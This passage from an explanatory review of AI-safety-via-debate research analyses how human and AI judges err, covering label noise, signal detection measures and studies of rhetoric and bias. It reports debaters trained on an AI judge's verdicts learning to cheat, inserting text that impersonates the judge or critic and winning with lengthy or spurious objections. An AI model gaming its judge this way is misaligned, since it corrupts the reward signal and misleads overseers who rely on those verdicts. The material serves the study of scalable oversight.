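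The researchers attribute the split between successes and failures to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. In the gpt-oss pairing, judges who reached correct verdicts had done their own checking in 67–82% of cases under consultancy, but in only 16–31% with a critic. Instead, they summarised the critic's objection without testing it. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics problems and described the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. The May paper, however, had found that raw ability did not predict the split.

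Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Adding rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and the researchers conceded in the comments on their post that this form of debate isn't adversarial. A critic trained to win might learn to mislead the judge, but the researchers measured only the labels, and nobody trained a model on them to test this.

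### Training on an AI judge's verdicts

Kenton and colleagues trained debaters on sampled verdicts. The debaters were copies of one Gemini model, and the judge was a weaker Gemini model that was not updated. One debater, Alice, proposed a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and the other, Bob, criticised it. A comparison run used the same judge without Bob. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, not for training.

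Without Bob, Alice learned to cheat. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She began inserting text that impersonated the judge or Bob, and was doing so in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Sampling the judge eight times did not prevent any of this, because averaging removes only random error.

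With Bob, the judge remained accurate for much longer and Alice kept most of her gains. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when an automatic checker with the correct answers supplied the rewards. The difference between the peaks with and without Bob is small and comes from four debate runs and three comparison runs. The lasting accuracy matters more in practice, since developers without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

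These results required limiting Bob's criticisms to 150 words. In early runs without the limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to deceive the judge unless the rules restrict them. Wells, Velja and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026). According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer in that experiment also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

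Random noise may have slowed learning too. In another test, Kenton and colleagues set Bob's rewards using the correct answers, which he didn't see. He learned to classify Alice's solutions well when rewarded for doing so himself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts were either too noisy to give a clear signal or too hard for Bob to change, but they did not test which.

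### Does label noise wash out?

Neural networks can learn from very noisy labels. A network trained to recognise handwritten digits still performs well when each correct label comes with twenty noisy ones, as long as the correct label remains slightly more common than any wrong one. If the noisy labels are drawn evenly from the ten digits, the right digit gets about 3 labels in 21 and each wrong digit gets 2. For a yes-or-no verdict, the same mixture gives a flip rate of about 48%, and by the formula above, learning as much would take 441 times as many labels as it would without noise. Collecting that many would be expensive but possible. An optimist can therefore argue that flawed human verdicts should make a trained system slightly worse, not dangerous.

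The reply is that human errors are predictable. If most people fall for a certain kind of argument, the wrong verdict is the most common one, so the condition behind the digit result fails for those arguments. More data then makes the judge model better at predicting the mistake. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robot that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people who rated it. Their mistake wasn't random, and more raters watching the same video would have made it too.

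A judging error can be rare in the training data and still determine which strategy the debaters learn. Suppose 1% of debates contain a trick that wins 90% of the time for the wrong side, and honest arguments win 80% of the time. Even if a judge model predicted people's verdicts perfectly, the debaters would win more often by using the trick in every debate.

How far they go in that direction depends on the training. A penalty for drifting from the starting model can discourage strange strategies, and experiments on summarising text support this up to a point. As developers weakened the penalty, letting the model optimise further for an imperfect judge's ratings, the predicted ratings kept rising, but people's actual preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell.

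Kenton and colleagues found evidence that a judge's errors can be easier to learn than the task. When rewards came from the correct answers, Alice did noticeably better on her training problems than on new ones. When they came from the AI judge, this gap was much smaller, and it widened less when she trained on only a fifth of the problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that mathematical skills tend to be specific to a problem, while a weakness in the judge can be exploited on nearly all problems. Their judge was a language model, and people's weaknesses may be less uniform, but the optimist's argument depends on errors being hard to generalise, which was not the case in this experiment.

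Developers can check during training for tricks that work on the judge model. Irving and colleagues propose showing the same debate to the judge model and to a person, and measuring how often they agree. The debates have to be recent because the debaters' tactics change. The comparison reveals tricks that work only on the judge model, but it misses those that also work on people, because the model and the person will agree on the wrong winner.

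## How much real judges vary and err in debates

Experiments can show whether judges' mistakes are random or systematic, but it takes three measurements: how often the same judge gives the same verdict on the same debate twice, how often different judges agree about one debate, and how often verdicts match a known right answer. Most debate experiments report only the last. (Calculations without a named source are simple arithmetic, here and in the rest of this part.)

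### Separating the sources of error

Score each verdict 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If judges are right a fraction a of the time, the variance of a single score is a(1 − a), and it splits into three parts:

a(1 − a) = variation within a judge + variation between judges + variation between debates

The first part is half the rate at which judges contradict their own earlier verdicts. The first two parts together are half the rate at which two different judges contradict each other. The rest comes from differences between debates, because nearly everyone judges some debates correctly and nearly everyone gets others wrong.

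Suppose judges are right 70% of the time, so the total variance is 0.21. They repeat their own verdicts 80% of the time and match each other 68% of the time.

| Source of variation | Calculation | Variance | What averages it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within a judge | (1 − 0.80)/2 | 0.10 | more verdicts from anyone |
| Between judges | (1 − 0.68)/2 − 0.10 | 0.06 | more judges |
| Between debates | 0.21 − 0.16 | 0.05 | neither |

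Dividing the last part by the total gives the correlation between two judges' scores on the same debate, 0.05/0.21 = 0.24. By the formula for correlated raters, even a very large panel of these judges is only about as informative as four independent ones.

Accuracy alone can't show any of this. As with fresh and frozen noise, with only one verdict per debate, expected accuracy is the same whether each judge has a 70% chance of being right about every debate or all judges are right about the same 70% of debates.

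A large panel gets a debate right if most people do, so variation between debates isn't always harmful. Finding the debates that most people get wrong takes many verdicts per debate. Distinguishing a debate that 60% of people get right from one that splits people evenly takes about 100 verdicts.

### Sensitivity and leaning

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge leans towards one side. *Signal detection theory* separates this leaning from the ability to tell which speaker is right. It represents the judge's impression of a debate as a number, which is higher the more convincing the first speaker seems. Impressions vary randomly, but their average is d′ ("d-prime") standard deviations higher when the first speaker is right than when the second speaker is. The judge picks the first speaker whenever the impression is above a threshold.

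Let H be how often the judge picks the first speaker when the first speaker is right, and F how often the judge picks the first speaker when the second is right. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. A d′ of 0 means the judge is guessing, and a negative d′ means the judge tends to pick the wrong side. The leaning is c, and negative values favour the first speaker.

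If each speaker is right half the time, a judge with H = 0.70 and F = 0.30 and a judge with H = 0.95 and F = 0.55 are both right 70% of the time. The first judge has d′ = 1.05 and no leaning. The second has d′ = 1.52 but leans heavily towards the first speaker (c = −0.89), and would be right 78% of the time without that leaning.

A judge's leaning towards the first or second speaker is a systematic error, but showing half the judges the speeches in the opposite order cancels it on average. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well a judge tells the right side from the wrong one. It can be the same for a judge who wavers on every debate and one who is reliably fooled by some debates, and only repeated verdicts from the same judge on the same debate can distinguish the two.

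### What the early experiments compared

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy, where they heard from only one adviser. The debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) also hid a text from the judges and used language models as debaters. Debate again helped both human judges and weaker models acting as judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

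Later work qualified these results. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Some of the early benefit may therefore have come from debaters passing on facts that the judge lacked. The comparison was also fairly easy to beat, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, knew of no published test in which any such protocol gave human judges an advantage over a leading model that argued for the answer it believed.

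These are comparisons of average accuracy. They show that debate removed some errors, but not whether the remaining ones were random or shared.

### Rhetoric on one side

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can move human judges. A language model wrote debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The model then rewrote one side's later speeches in one of four ways: building them around the opening facts (anchoring), using fallacies, adding professional-sounding jargon or making them longer. Each side's speeches were rewritten equally often. The analysis covers 369 people recruited online, who each judged one of the 68 debates without reading the story, with a small bonus for a correct verdict.

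The rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant on its own, and the study was too small to rank the techniques.

The error caused by rhetoric is systematic, so a larger panel makes it worse. If people would otherwise split evenly, a shift of 8.6 percentage points gives the side with the rhetoric 58.6% of individual votes, but about 96% of majority verdicts from panels of 101.

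Two features of the design affect how far the result applies to real debates. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rhetoric and moved none away, so the 8.6-point estimate covers only rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge. This may be realistic, because trained debaters would also select what works. Less realistically, the opponent's speeches stayed the same whatever the rewritten side did, so no opponent ever told the judge that an argument was padded or fallacious. Debate relies on such replies to expose bad arguments.

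The rhetoric also helped the second speaker more than the first. In the 72 verdicts on unaltered debates, people chose the first speaker 71% of the time. This fell to 50% with rhetoric for the second speaker and was 67% with rhetoric for the first. The 8.6-point figure averages the two effects.

People were also poor at noticing the rhetoric. After giving their verdicts, 55.2% of those who had read an altered debate reported some biased arguing, compared with 48.6% of those who had read an unaltered one. This difference (d′ = 0.17) is indistinguishable from guessing in a sample of this size. The 88 people who correctly named the biased side had voted for it less often than the others (48% against 63%). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising a bias may lead people to discount the argument. But people were asked about bias after the verdict, so they may have called a side biased because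 they had already rejected it.

### Story or speaking order?

People were right in only about 51% of these debates overall. Among the 242 people whose explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72% for a story about a missing quarterback and 29% for one about a missing briefcase. If 29% is the true rate, a majority of 15 people would accuse the right suspect in the briefcase story only about 4% of the time. The differences between stories imply a correlation of roughly 0.1 between judges, though this is a rough estimate because there were only four stories. At that correlation, an unlimited panel gives as much information as ten independent people.

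A story about a stolen necklace shows how people come to share a mistake. The thief's high heels had left marks, and 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence like this correctly identified the thief. Only 4 of the other 16 did. Many had noticed that an innocent colonel had large pockets and concluded that he could have hidden the necklace.

Liu and colleagues also report a strong effect of speaking order. People were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when they spoke second. Taken at face value, this gives d′ = 0.1 and c = −0.3, meaning almost no ability to find the culprit and a clear leaning towards the first speaker. But the culprit's accuser always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and always second in the other two, so the same pattern would appear if the other two stories were harder. Running each story in both orders would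 show whether order or difficulty was responsible. The main result doesn't have this problem, because both sides of every story received the rhetoric.

Each person gave one verdict, so the data can't separate a judge's own inconsistency from differences between judges. Roughly 18 people judged each unaltered debate and four or five judged each altered one, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. The 80% agreement it does report is between two researchers who sorted people's written explanations into categories. The responses are public, so others could calculate agreement between judges, although four or five verdicts are too few to show much about a single debate.

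### Answers before and after a debate

The people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* answered before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. One pair of opposing claims was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded research and then gave up. In the main debate group of 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correcting for multiple tests). Among 80 people who questioned a single AI consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

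People in the debate group answered once before the debate and once after it, so a changed answer could reflect persuasion or wavering. The study had no control group answering twice without reading anything to show how often people switch anyway. Such a group would have been useful because the debate group started well below the other groups' average of 51%. If that low start was partly bad luck in noisy first answers, the second answers would have improved even without a debate.

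Pooling more of the data reduces this problem. Another 232 people also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Across these people and the first 92, 324 in all, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points (95% interval roughly 5 to 16). Of these, 58 switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. If people who started near 50% were only wavering, about as many would have switched in each direction, so the debates did help, though probably by less than the 16 points in the main group.

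Debate reduced shared misconceptions but did not remove them. In the main group, people who began with a false belief about the general topic went from 20% to 44% correct. When the researchers grouped people's answers into panels of three, the majority was right 62.5% of the time. It was right in 83% of panels where most members had started with the correct general belief, and in 42% of panels where most had started with the false one.

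### Confidence and discussion

Judges' answers after a debate were more often correct when the judges were more confident. Across the pooled debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of answers were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and kept just 27.6% of the answers. Weighting panel votes by confidence raised the panels' accuracy from 62.5% to 65.3%, a difference of two panels out of 72.

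The detective debates give the opposite result. The 107 people who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, possibly because a misleading clue makes people both wrong and confident. Consultancy had a similar effect in the before-and-after experiment, where average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy did not improve.

Discussion also raised confidence without raising accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

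In a hybrid protocol, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI judges, one prompted to hold the correct general belief and the other the false one. People's accuracy was 50.5% before the debate, 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the discussion, and neither increase was statistically significant. The AI judges gained from the debate and then lost most of the gain in discussion:

| Judge in the hybrid protocol | Before the debate | After the debate | After the discussion |
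| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who began with the correct belief | 64.9% | 66.7% | 70.2% |
| People who began with the false belief | 33.3% | 39.6% | 41.7% |
| AI given the correct belief | 83.7% | 98.8% | 88.4% |
| AI given the false belief | 22.1% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

The AI judges' average confidence stayed between 84 and 89, even for judges that were right less than a third of the time. Stated confidence would therefore have been little help in telling accurate judges from inaccurate ones.

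### Questions vary more than people

Recchia and colleagues' experiment separates differences between people from differences between questions better than either debate study, though it didn't involve debates. They gave 106 freelancers the same 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. Participants gave a probability for each answer, saw GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate, then spent about 20 minutes on online research and revised it again. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

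In a statistical model of the log-odds of a correct answer, the standard deviation was 0.29 between people and 0.85 between questions. The odds of a correct answer are about 0.75 times the average for a person one standard deviation below average, and 0.43 times the average for a question one standard deviation harder than average. The variance between questions was more than eight times the variance between people, so replacing one rater with another would change little compared with changing the question.

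GPT-4 was probably one source of shared mistakes. Participants finished with 73% to 74% of questions correct, about the same as GPT-4's 75%. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, their confidence in its answer kept rising after they did their own research. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer. Half the participants also received research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer, and they did no better overall.

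Nobody answered the same question twice with the same information, so this experiment can't measure how often judges change their own answers either. The best figure for that still comes from a task other than judging debates, in which ten people compared the same AI responses twice, three days apart, and made the same choice 68% of the time.

### Variation in language-model judges

A language model with its *temperature* set to 0 always chooses the most likely next word, while at higher settings it samples. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* ran the commercial models at temperature 0, which makes them close to deterministic judges. A higher temperature adds random variation, but the developers choose how much, and it needn't resemble the variation in people.

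Changing the answer order affected some models far more than resampling probably would. The researchers showed every debate in both orders, so unlike in the detective study, order wasn't tied to the material. The table shows a signal detection analysis of the results.

| Judge | Picks first speaker when first is right | Picks first speaker when second is right | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
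| People, unaltered detective debates (order tied to story) | 75% | 68% | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 58% | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68% | 73% | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted with a false general belief | 7% | 91% | −2.8 | 0.1 |

Llama could tell the right side from the wrong one but was strongly biased towards the first speaker. Gemma had the same bias and no detectable ability to identify the right side. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect, but when prompted with a false belief it picked the wrong side more than 90% of the time. Averaging over both speaking orders would correct Llama's bias but not Claude's error.

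Different models also disagree with each other. Liu and colleagues had six models from three companies judge all 68 detective debates. On the four unaltered debates, pairs of models gave the same verdict 48% of the time, about as often as coin flips would match. Yet individual models could be very consistent across versions of the same story. Gemini 3.1 Pro accused the innocent suspect in all 17 versions of the briefcase story, while GPT-5.4 accused the culprit in all 17.

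The researchers had planned to compare people with models but left the comparison out of the paper. The published verdicts allow a rough version:

| Story | Side that spoke first | People who were right | Model verdicts that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing quarterback | culprit's accuser | 72% | 51% |
| Diamond necklace | culprit's accuser | 66% | 34% |
| Missing briefcase | innocent suspect's accuser | 29% | 56% |
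| Leprechaun's trophy | innocent suspect's accuser | 51% | 71% |

The models did worse on the two stories that people found easier. People chose the first speaker 61% of the time, compared with 40% for the models. The human percentages cover only people who explained their verdicts, and four stories are too few for a general conclusion. But on these debates, using the six models to predict where people go wrong would have misled a developer.

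Models also respond differently to starting with a false belief. People who began with one improved by 24 points after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4, prompted with a false belief, went from 13% to 8% correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. As in the May 2026 study of AI judges as sources of reward, the outcome depended heavily on the model. A prompted belief may not work like a real one, since the prompt included instructions both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change that answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

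AI judges prompted with a false belief also differ in their confidence. The chance that they were more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect one was between 10% and 37%, where 50% would mean that confidence carried no information. Weighting their votes by confidence would therefore favour the errors.

Going from three Claude Sonnet 4 judges to seven produced no significant improvement under any voting or discussion rule. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven identical models.

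AI judges are still useful for tests that would exhaust people. Developers can have a model judge the same debate thousands of times, swap the speakers or reword a speech, and measure how much the verdict changes. These tests reveal faults in a protocol, and they measure the judge completely if the same model will supply the verdicts in training. They don't measure how often people waver or which mistakes people share. AI judges may also help to choose which debates to show people, as they did in the detective study. The researchers showed people only rhetoric that had moved at least one model. It also moved people on average, but nobody knows how much the screening helped, because the study didn't test people on rhetoric that had failed to move the models.
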